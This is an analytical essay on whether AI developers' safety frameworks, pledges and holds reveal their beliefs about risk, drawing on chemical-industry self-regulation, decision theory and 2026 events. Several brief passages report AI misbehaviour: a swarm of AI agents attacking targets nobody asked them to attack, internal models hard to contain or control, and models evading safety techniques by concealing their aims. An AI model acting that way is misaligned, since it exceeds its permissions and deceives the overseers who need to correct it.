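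The 1990 comparison is a limited test of who makes a promise. Members had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to an association that dated back to 1872 and also lobbied for the industry, so many had joined for other reasons. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 knew that membership required Responsible Care. They too were dirtier than those that stayed out, although the statistical evidence was weaker.

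Members did not clean up faster afterwards. When King and Lenox compared members with non-members, members' emissions relative to similar factories improved more slowly, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each company with itself over time, but that test had little statistical power because few companies joined or left. They were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

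In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a representative of the association replied that it had since replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The findings therefore describe the scheme's first years, when a member could neglect its promises and stay in.

Applied to AI, the study suggests that a developer with more to hide may gain more from signing, a motive the conditional-promise model omits. If signing is worth 20 to the worried developer instead of 12, it will accept an expected loss of 18, and both types sign. Companies with alarming test results might then be as eager to sign as companies with reassuring ones.

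But the duties in Responsible Care applied from the first day, whereas an if-then commitment may not be triggered for years. Government data also later let researchers measure the pollution that chemical companies were hiding, while no public register records the dangers of unreleased models. And high emissions don't show that a company was worried, since it may not have feared what it was emitting at all.

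### What expulsion changes

If careless companies join because nobody will throw them out, a scheme that expels members should attract better ones. Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested this in 2003 by comparing four trade-association schemes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), dirtier companies tended to join at least one of the schemes, while cleaner companies tended to join another. The schemes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox considers expulsion a likely explanation but not a proven one. With only four schemes, some other difference between the industries could explain the pattern.

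Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how expulsion worked among chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers. Their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and later expelled nine more for refusing site audits. Distributors accepted this partly because the manufacturers that supplied them wanted evidence of safe practice and could take their business elsewhere. The association did not publish the names of expelled companies, so the public could not easily tell them from companies that had never joined.

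Lenox also found that companies join a scheme for different reasons. In Responsible Care, large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont seem to have taken part because the industry's reputation was largely their own, and the scheme would probably have collapsed without them. Dirtier companies joined for the protection it offered. The membership list mixed the two groups, as a list of AI developers with safety frameworks might.

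AI frameworks lack this kind of discipline because each company writes its own and no association can take it away. Even if one could, the threat of expulsion would not screen developers the way it screened chemical distributors. Distributors faced regular site audits, so a careless one could expect trouble soon. A developer can break a promise to stop only after the trigger is met, so the threat would deter developers that expect to meet it from joining, but not those that don't.

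Mexico's Clean Industry Program shows that a promise can be useful to outsiders even if it attracts those who find it easy to keep. The program certified factories that volunteered to meet environmental standards. Foster and Gutierrez (2016) found that factories with lower compliance costs were more likely to seek a certificate, and certification seems to have had little effect on their emissions. But the authorities appear to have used it to target inspections better, which reduced pollution overall. A regulator could use AI developers' promises in the same way and look harder at developers that refuse to make them. To check its suspicions, though, it would need access to a developer's models and test results, whereas the Mexican inspectors could visit the factory.

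### Treaties and climate pledges

Researchers disagree about how much a promise improves signatories' behaviour, since those who sign may be the ones who would have behaved well anyway. Beth Simmons credited the International Monetary Fund's treaty rules on currency with changing states' behaviour. Von Stein challenged this, finding that states signed when compliance was already easy. In 2005, Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had looked similar beforehand, and still found that signatories were less likely to restrict currency payments.

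The main question is whether the researchers could observe everything that led states to sign. Matching similar states removes differences that appear in the data, such as trade and economic growth, but not differences in governments' private intentions. Von Stein's method tried to allow for hidden differences, but it required stronger statistical assumptions. For AI, the hidden difference is what each developer believes about risk, which is what outsiders want to know. Matching two developers by size and products would not reveal it.

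The comparison is also limited because the currency rules applied continuously to many states over decades, and researchers could see each year who broke them. By contrast, only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, and few of their promises to stop have come close to applying.

Company climate pledges are closer to safety frameworks, since each company writes its own. Bingler and colleagues (2024) used a language model to measure what share of the climate commitments in large companies' annual reports were vague. The share was larger for companies that publicly supported a voluntary initiative on climate disclosure and smaller for companies that investors had targeted directly. The wording of a company's commitments was therefore a better guide to how serious they were than whether it had joined an initiative. But anyone can eventually compare a climate pledge with the company's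 emissions, whereas a promise to stop is never tested if the developer doesn't reach its trigger. A developer that expects never to reach it therefore expects to give up little by making even a specific promise.

### The timing of Anthropic's change

According to the model, a developer may keep a conditional promise while the trigger seems remote and drop it as the trigger approaches. Suppose the developer loses 3 by rewriting the promise early and 15 by rewriting it after the trigger has fired, because a late rewrite looks much worse. Stopping would mean a net loss of 30, so the developer would rewrite the promise rather than stop. If the chance of a trigger is 5%, waiting has an expected loss of 0.75, and the developer leaves the promise alone. Once the chance passes 20%, the expected loss from waiting exceeds 3 and the developer rewrites at once. At 60%, for example, the expected loss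 is 9.

Anthropic's history fits this pattern. It made its promise to pause in 2023, when the highest levels of its policy seemed far enough away to leave undefined. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when both conditions for a pause, reaching the capability and lacking the protections, had become realistic prospects. Its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready in time.

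If this explains the change, the rewrite is evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected dangerous capabilities soon and thought a pause would achieve too little to justify what they would give up. It is not evidence that they thought the capabilities harmless, because even a frightened leader may see little value in stopping alone. People who saw the rewrite as proof of complacency may have inferred the opposite of what the leaders believed about capabilities, even if they were right about the company's willingness to stop.

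Karnofsky offers a different explanation, that the revision came mainly from learning about design flaws and not from a recent loss of hope in regulation. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and he now thinks promises to pause alone were never a good idea. In his view, the original policy based its requirements on what would make the risk low in the abstract, when it should have based them on what a company could achieve. On this account, Anthropic should have dropped the promise even if the trigger had been 20 years away.

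The two explanations partly overlap. Much of the harm Karnofsky describes came from preparing for the higher thresholds, and a company does not change its plans to prepare for a threshold it expects to reach in 20 years. He also wants a policy to achieve the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". A promise that is likely to force a long pause fails that standard partly because it is likely to apply. The flaw may have been tolerable while the trigger was distant and become urgent as the company approached it.

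Dated internal forecasts would help to distinguish the two explanations. Karnofsky's would be much more plausible if Anthropic's leaders thought the higher thresholds were remote when he began pushing for the new policy in February 2025. A sharp rise in their estimates before the push would instead favor the model's explanation. The date alone cannot settle this, because nobody outside the company knows what its leaders expected at the time.

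Knowing which promises survived, and how likely the company thought they were to apply, would also help show why it revised its policy. A company correcting bad design would be expected to revise rigid promises whether or not they were about to apply, and to accept better-targeted but equally burdensome promises in their place. If it were avoiding a trigger, it would drop the promises about to apply and keep the remote ones. Version 3.0 still promises a delay if no rival will soon have a comparable model, but Karnofsky believes that some rivals are close behind, so this promise may have seemed unlikely to apply. Its survival slightly favours the model's explanation. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had recorded, when it wrote the new policy, how likely it thought each surviving promise was to force a delay.

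Poor design is the better explanation if other developers far from their thresholds also abandon promises to pause and give the same reasons, but the approaching threshold is if developers rewrite such promises mainly when a model is about to reach one. OpenAI's reported rewrite fits the second explanation because it came after the company's Astra model approached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, although a serious security breach at about the same time gave the company another reason to revisit its rules.

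## Whether a choice can show belief apart from values, costs and rivals

Developers can sign and rewrite promises for many reasons, so an outsider may prefer to watch what a developer does with a model it could release. A hold, meaning a pause, delay, restriction or cancellation that involves some loss to the developer, is harder to fake than a promise. But whether a developer holds back depends on how much it cares about the harm, what it would lose and what its rivals would do, as well as on its beliefs about risk.

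### The break-even probability

Let p be the developer's estimate of the chance that releasing a model will cause serious harm, L the weight it gives that harm, and C the cost of holding back. L and C use the same unit, so an L of 100 means that the developer would give up 100 to prevent a harm it was sure would happen. It holds the model back if

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C ÷ L

Suppose C is 10 and the developer holds back. Its estimate must be above 10% if L is 100, but only above 1% if L is 1,000. Holding back sets a minimum for the estimate and releasing sets a maximum, but neither shows how far the estimate is from that limit.

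Now suppose that if the developer holds back, the same harm would happen anyway with probability r, because a competitor would release a similar model. Holding back then averts only part of the expected harm, and the condition becomes

p > C ÷ (L × (1 − r))

With C at 10, L at 100 and r at 80%, the break-even is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. A developer that puts the risk at 40% goes ahead, because holding back would avert an expected harm of 8, which is less than C. The table shows the break-even for other values, with C still at 10.

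| Chance that the harm happens anyway | Break-even if L is 100 | Break-even if L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 20% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 5% |
| 95% | Never holds | 20% |

In the bottom row, the developer with an L of 100 would release a model even if it were certain the model would do harm. This is the arithmetic behind Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would achieve little. Rivals may also raise C, since customers can switch to them during a hold.

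If an outsider knows that C is 10, but knows only that L is between 100 and 1,000 and r is between 0% and 80%, they learn very little from either choice. A hold shows that p is above 1% and a release shows that it is below 50%, so any estimate between those two figures is consistent with both choices.

A company's legal duties don't determine L either. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. That duty lets its directors give weight to harm to others, but the directors decide how much.

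### Why watching more choices may not help

Decision theorists have known since at least the 1960s that even many choices may not reveal p and L separately.

The usual way to measure someone's beliefs is to offer them bets. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, explains why this can mislead, using the example of a woman whose paralysed husband may recover. Extra money would be worth more to her if he did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thinks recovery is 50% likely and would value money three times as much if it happened. She will then bet as though recovery were 75% likely. Someone who saw only her bets could not tell her apart from a woman who thought recovery was 75% likely and valued money equally either way.

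The economist Drèze states the general result that probabilities and values enter such decisions only as products, so choices reveal the product but not its parts. Tsakas shows that this holds even if an observer could see the woman choose between every possible pair of bets. Likewise, a developer with a p of 10% and an L of 100 will hold and release models in the same circumstances as one with a p of 1% and an L of 1,000.

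Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that money is worth the same whatever happens. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention and argues that the probabilities economists derive from it need not match the beliefs of the person choosing. Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

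Catastrophes make the distortion extreme. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines a political expert who is convinced that a candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she wouldn't care about any money she had won. Her bets would suggest that she expected him to lose. Similarly, an AI executive who fears a catastrophe could keep all their shares because the proceeds of selling them would be useless afterwards.

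Researchers have proposed several ways to separate beliefs from values, all of which need something beyond the choices themselves. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds preferences under hypothetical probabilities. For example, an outsider could ask a developer whether it would release a model if everyone agreed that the chance of harm was 5%, then 10%, and so on. The answers would show the highest chance of harm the developer would accept, and its actual choice would show whether its own estimate was above or below that level. But the answers are only statements, which a developer can distort. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in some similar way.

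Drèze relies on actions or news that change the odds by a known amount. Suppose the developer and outsiders agree that a security measure cuts the chance of harm by one percentage point. If the most the developer will pay for it is 1, L must be 100. If the developer has no rivals, a hold that costs 10 then shows that p is above 10%. Drèze's example is a sailor who can get the odds of a storm from the weather office, but AI developers have no equivalent source for the odds of a catastrophe.

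Tsakas uses a second uncertainty in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the husband has joined a trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting a new drug. Once his wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care whether he got the drug, so her bets on whether he did reveal what she believes. Suppose they show that she would think it 60% likely that he got the drug if he recovered and 30% likely if he didn't. She must then think recovery is 67% likely, because only that figure makes the two chances average out at 50%. By Bayes' rule, she must also think recovery would be 53% likely if he had not had the drug, which is the belief the observer wanted to measure. The method requires bets that a person would still want to win after the bad outcome, so it might work for a limited cyberattack, if executives agreed to take part, but not for human extinction.

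### People in the same company disagree

The formula also treats a developer as one person with one estimate. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

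Neither OpenAI's reply nor Anthropic's included an estimate of the danger. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It added that it had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to improve security.

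The report is good evidence that people inside the companies disagree, but poor evidence of how many hold each view. The sources were anonymous, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones.

A larger group had signed a milder statement in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of a real risk that AI development would accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing development. Someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign that request.

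Even people who agree about the danger can act differently. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Hubinger put his own estimate of the danger above 10% within ten years. Yet Hubinger stayed. Perhaps he and Coxon disagreed about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company, which is a belief about influence rather than danger.

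Executives are not necessarily less worried about AI risk than their staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That estimate is for AI as a whole, however, while p in the formula is for one developer's model. Amodei could believe the overall chance of disaster is 25% and still think that Anthropic's next release would add almost nothing to it.

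When executives' estimates of a model's risk differ, the company's choice depends on how it makes decisions. Suppose three executives put the risk at 2%, 8% and 30%, and all agree that release is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. If they vote, they release the model by two to one. If they average their estimates, they get about 13% and hold it back. An outsider who inferred from the release that the company put the risk below 10% would be right about only two of the three executives.

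It isn't obvious whose estimate would prevail at Anthropic. A company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

### One developer at two dates

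Outsiders who don't know L can still learn how a developer's estimate changed by comparing two of its decisions. Suppose a developer releases a model when a hold would have cost it 10, and later holds one back at a cost of 20. With no rivals, its first estimate was below 10 ÷ L and its second is above 20 ÷ L, so its estimate has at least doubled. This works only if L stayed the same, and new leaders could change it. The conclusion can also fail if r changed. If r fell from 80% to 50% between the two decisions, the first estimate could have been as high as 50 ÷ L and the second as low as 40 ÷ L, so the developer might have become less worried.

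Amodei's views on slowing down provide a real comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 but that the industry now had to do it. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets they had not been asked to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

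Both reasons imply a higher p, and Amodei led Anthropic at both dates. But his essay also contains another explanation. He thought researchers could learn little about alignment from the models of 2023 because those models were too weak, so nobody could have made good use of the time gained by slowing down then. On that account, slowing down became more useful, whether or not his estimate of the danger rose.

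Anthropic's circumstances had changed as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. A leader may lose less than its rivals from a slowdown that applies to everyone. The incident and the acceleration are specific enough to make a real change of mind likely, but Anthropic gave up little by publishing the essay. The company committed to only one of the essay's three steps without waiting for others, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.

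A comparison over time also has to involve choices the developer made freely. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that an outsider would have had trouble telling the suspension from a voluntary pause.

### Developers with similar costs

Two developers that face the same rivals and would lose the same amount by holding back differ only in p and L. If one holds back and the other releases, the one that holds back has the higher p × L. It may think the danger is greater (a higher p), or it may care more about the same danger (a higher L).

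A comparison from February 2026 shows how little outsiders may learn from this in practice. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes releases by OpenAI and Google that month. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as "High" for cybersecurity, and argued that ambiguous wording in its framework exempted it from some of the safeguards that critics thought it had to apply. Google released a much stronger version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode. It first said that its tests of an earlier model covered the new version, and later said that it had run additional tests.

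Since both companies went ahead, an outsider can infer an upper limit on how risky each thought it was, but not which company thought the risk was higher. OpenAI announced a dangerous capability and Google didn't, but Google may have had no such finding to announce, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was more concerned. The costs of a delay probably differed too, because Google has a large advertising business to support it in the meantime.

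### Spending that pays off only if the danger is real

If a measure would be worthless if AI were safe, a company that pays for it must think there is some chance that AI is dangerous. Insurance is an example, but it would be no use after an incident that left no one alive to claim. Even for catastrophes that people survived, cover may not be available. Anthropic warned in its share filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

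Anthropic mentioned to Axios that it had delayed pre-training, giving up time for better security. That choice makes sense if the company fears what thieves could do with the model, but also if it thinks the model is harmless and doesn't want competitors to steal it.

Safety spending can also help a company recruit. Amodei wrote in November that, of the thousands of candidates Anthropic had recruited, many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This may be good for safety across the industry, but it means a company that isn't worried about risk could fund the same practices to attract staff.

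Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers the record mixed. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act for reasons that outsiders can't easily see.

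Safety spending should also be compared with revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, so a safety programme costing $100 million would take about 0.6% of one quarter's revenue. Spending on that scale is compatible with a low p, a low L or both. If a company secretly spent money on protections with no commercial use, that would be better evidence, because the company could not have been doing it for its reputation.

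### Lobbying for rules that would bind the developer too

A rule that makes every developer hold back lowers the break-even, because no rival can then cause the harm instead. The earlier developer, with a p of 40%, an L of 100 and an r of 80%, won't hold back alone, because its break-even is 50%. But if a rule would bring r down to zero, its break-even falls to 10% and it will support the rule. The same beliefs can therefore lead a developer to release a model and to ask for restrictions on models like it, though doing both may look hypocritical. An outsider who knew C, L and r could infer from both choices that p was between 10% and 50%, but from the release alone only that p was below 50%.

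This inference fails if the rule would benefit the developer by hurting its competitors. C would then be negative, and even a developer whose p is zero would support the rule. Trent makes this accusation about Amodei's call to slow the frontier, which he says "functions like a moat".

Some details of Amodei's November proposals count against that explanation. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with every regulation. A company seeking mainly to protect itself would more naturally ask for one national standard and a shield from lawsuits, although supporting a proposal is much easier than obeying it.

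California's Senate Bill 53 allows a partial test, because Anthropic endorsed it and then had to comply. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law shortly before it took effect, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document was much thinner and defined levels of risk without binding the company to particular protections. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic was minimising its legal commitments.

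The filing weakens the endorsement as evidence of concern, because it shows how little the law could constrain the company. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But the filing doesn't show that Anthropic was unconcerned, since lawyers at almost any company would advise keeping ambitious voluntary promises out of a document that the state can enforce.

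### Documents that a company did not choose to publish

Internal papers released by a court or a whistleblower could provide information that a developer's choices don't reveal. If executives had written that they put a model's risk at 15% and would release anything below 20%, outsiders would know both the estimate and the break-even point. The best evidence would be papers whose writers didn't expect outsiders to read them.

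Anthropic's share filing is a partial substitute for private evidence of its beliefs. The company wrote it for publication, but securities law penalises misleading statements to investors. In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people at the company share this concern. Anthropic also discloses that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, and that this may make it harder to measure whether they are aligned.

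The length of the risk section in a company's filing is a poor guide to how dangerous the company thinks its products are. Companies have a reason to list every conceivable danger, since a warning helps to protect them if investors later sue. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the length of these sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600, but that of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had said little about the risks to people other than investors.

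A company selling shares also wants to look like a good investment. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Because the company has one incentive to exaggerate the danger and another to reassure investors, the word "could" is compatible with a p of 0.1% or 25%. The disclosure about models that evade safety techniques is more useful, because it describes something the company has already observed and would be unlikely to invent for customers and investors.

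Documents that emerge through a lawsuit would have their own biases. Each side picks the pages that help its case, and employees who expect litigation learn to write carefully. One alarming email might reflect only one worried researcher's view. A dated forecast that leaders discussed before deciding on a release would be much stronger evidence, especially if it recorded what they thought their rivals would do.

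## How tightly AI developers have chosen to bind themselves

Anyone can read the terms on which a company may change its promises, even if its internal papers never become public. Those terms help determine how hard the promises are to revise, and developers have chosen different ones.

### Four frameworks compared

OpenAI's leaders have the final say over its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, subject to the board. They appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and may act without the group's advice, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but it doesn't promise to give the public advance notice of amendments or explain them. It did list its changes in the 2025 version, where, for example, it moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework.

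OpenAI's framework has an escape clause that applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI then "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

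OpenAI's clause is stricter than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, which applied as soon as a rival was on course to pass a threshold. But requiring OpenAI's safeguards to be more protective than the rival's can still be a low standard. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 80 on some scale and a careless competitor's rated 20, the clause would let OpenAI go down to 21, provided it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. That judgement becomes easier to reach as the rival's model makes the world more dangerous, because OpenAI's contribution then looks smaller.

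A developer using the clause METR once suggested would have had to admit that its own work was no longer safe. To use its own clause, OpenAI would by contrast have to claim that lowering its safeguards added little danger. Using it would therefore reveal more about OpenAI's view of a rival's model than about its view of its own.

The conditions suggest that OpenAI wanted to keep some protection even in a race, because a company that wanted an easy exit had no need to write them. The strongest rival explanation is that they place no burden on OpenAI until it invokes the clause, and that it can amend them before then. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds after the rewrite that Constantin reported in August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks.

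For the other developers, the best comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and asked seven outside experts to grade them. The table combines OpenAI's text with the reviewers' findings on the other three developers.

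| Developer and framework | Who decides | Promise to hold a model back | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse | Yes, but may lower safeguards if a rival lacks them | An internal group, plus outside testers when OpenAI thinks a model warrants them |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | No body clearly able to stop a release without the executives | Earlier promise to pause effectively void | No internal or external audit |
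| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Company leaders; the board has no specified power over releases | Earlier promise to pause weakened | No audit |
| xAI (August 2025) | Nobody named | No procedure links a threshold to a release decision | No advisory, audit or oversight body |

One of the institute's reviewers noted that all the developers excuse themselves from strict application when competitors do not follow similar practices.

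The experts' grades for safety frameworks follow the order of the table, with C+ for OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, C- for Meta and D for xAI. Each company's place in this order has a plausible explanation other than how worried the company is. Google DeepMind is one division of a very large company, and Google's ordinary management may decide on releases regardless of what the division writes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so a board veto would constrain him less than it would another chief executive.

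xAI is the hardest company to reconcile with such a ranking. Its framework has one of the most precise definitions of the harm it aims to prevent, a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Yet xAI does not name anyone to act when a model becomes that dangerous. Elon Musk, who controls the company, has warned of AI catastrophe for more than a decade. Either he is less worried than he sounds, or he is worried but doubts a framework would help. In the second case, the loosest of the four frameworks belongs to a company whose leader privately believes the risk is high.

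### Four companies loosened the same promise

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause alone if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made the pledge depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

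The panel had reasons to judge harshly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers are very concerned about it. The institute also relied mostly on public documents and could not verify what companies said about themselves. These weaknesses affect the grades more than the finding about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing two versions of a framework.

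Reduced worry is a less convincing explanation when four companies loosen their promises than when one does. Suppose each company had a 20% chance (an invented figure) of becoming less worried over the period, independently of the others. The chance that all four did so would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A cause that affected them all is much more likely. That cause could have been good news about safety, but the institute describes the first half of 2026 as a time when models crossed thresholds that the companies considered too consequential for release without strong restrictions. Competition and the approach of those thresholds fit that period better.

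Google DeepMind and Meta may also have been imitating Anthropic when they issued new versions of their safety commitments in April 2026, within eight weeks of Anthropic's rewrite. Once the company with the strongest reputation for caution has dropped a promise, others lose less by dropping theirs. How much a company loses by revising a promise therefore depends partly on how many rivals still make it, so keeping an unconditional pledge after every rival has dropped it would be better evidence of a company's beliefs than being the first to sign one.

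The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, within days of each other, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. All of them would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. None of them defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

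A developer that fears both the technology and its rivals would want such an agreement, but one that doesn't fear the technology could endorse it as easily, because it expects the conditions never to be met. Negotiating the missing terms would be better evidence that a developer fears the technology, particularly if it accepted a trigger that its own next model might reach.

### A "morally binding" pledge

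In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (30 September 2026), Duball reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their chief executives met President Trump. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into other systems, allow outside assessments, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

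If every company that the White House asked had signed, worried and unworried developers would have been equally likely to sign, and an outsider who thought a developer had a 50% chance of being worried would have no reason to change that estimate after seeing it sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, so it matters whether they were asked. Suppose the White House asked all eight companies, half were worried, and the two that did not sign were both unworried. Four of the six signatories would then be worried, so a signature would raise the estimate from 50% to 67%, the largest increase possible under these assumptions. If Microsoft and Amazon stayed out for reasons unrelated to worry about risk, the estimate would be closer to 50%.

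Companies had reasons to sign the pledge whatever they believed about risk. Three months earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, so each company had reason to stay on good terms with the government. According to Duball, the pledge also serves as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. A company unconcerned about risk might sign to avoid binding rules. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the pledge as a path to self-regulation.

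A company that breaks a morally binding promise may still face consequences. Even without a penalty clause, an administration that can delay a release has ways to punish a company that embarrasses it. But the risk of punishment depends on the president's continued interest, and the companies could not know in September how long that would last.

The pledge had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each signatory agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by then. The deadlines are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

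These tasks are a much larger step for some signatories than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety teams and outside evaluators, so meeting the December deadline will reveal almost nothing about them. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI builds one, that will be a burdensome step, but White House pressure would explain it just as well as a change of belief. Companies will reveal more later, when they decide how much an auditor may see and publish and what to do about an unwelcome finding.

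### What sixteen signatories of an earlier pledge did

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering testing, information sharing, security, the labelling of AI-generated content, public reporting and research. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the signatories had done by the end of 2024.

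The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the wording of the pledge. One indicator was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

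The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The study included five of the six companies that signed the 2026 pledge: OpenAI, Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Meta (67%) and Nvidia (50%). Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. All 16 had accepted similar obligations, yet their scores differed by as much as 70 percentage points, so knowing that a company had signed did little to help predict what it would show it had done.

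The scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored far higher than another on the same list of commitments was not necessarily more concerned about risk. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices secret. Apple had also had only about five months to act on the commitments, while the others had had more than 15.

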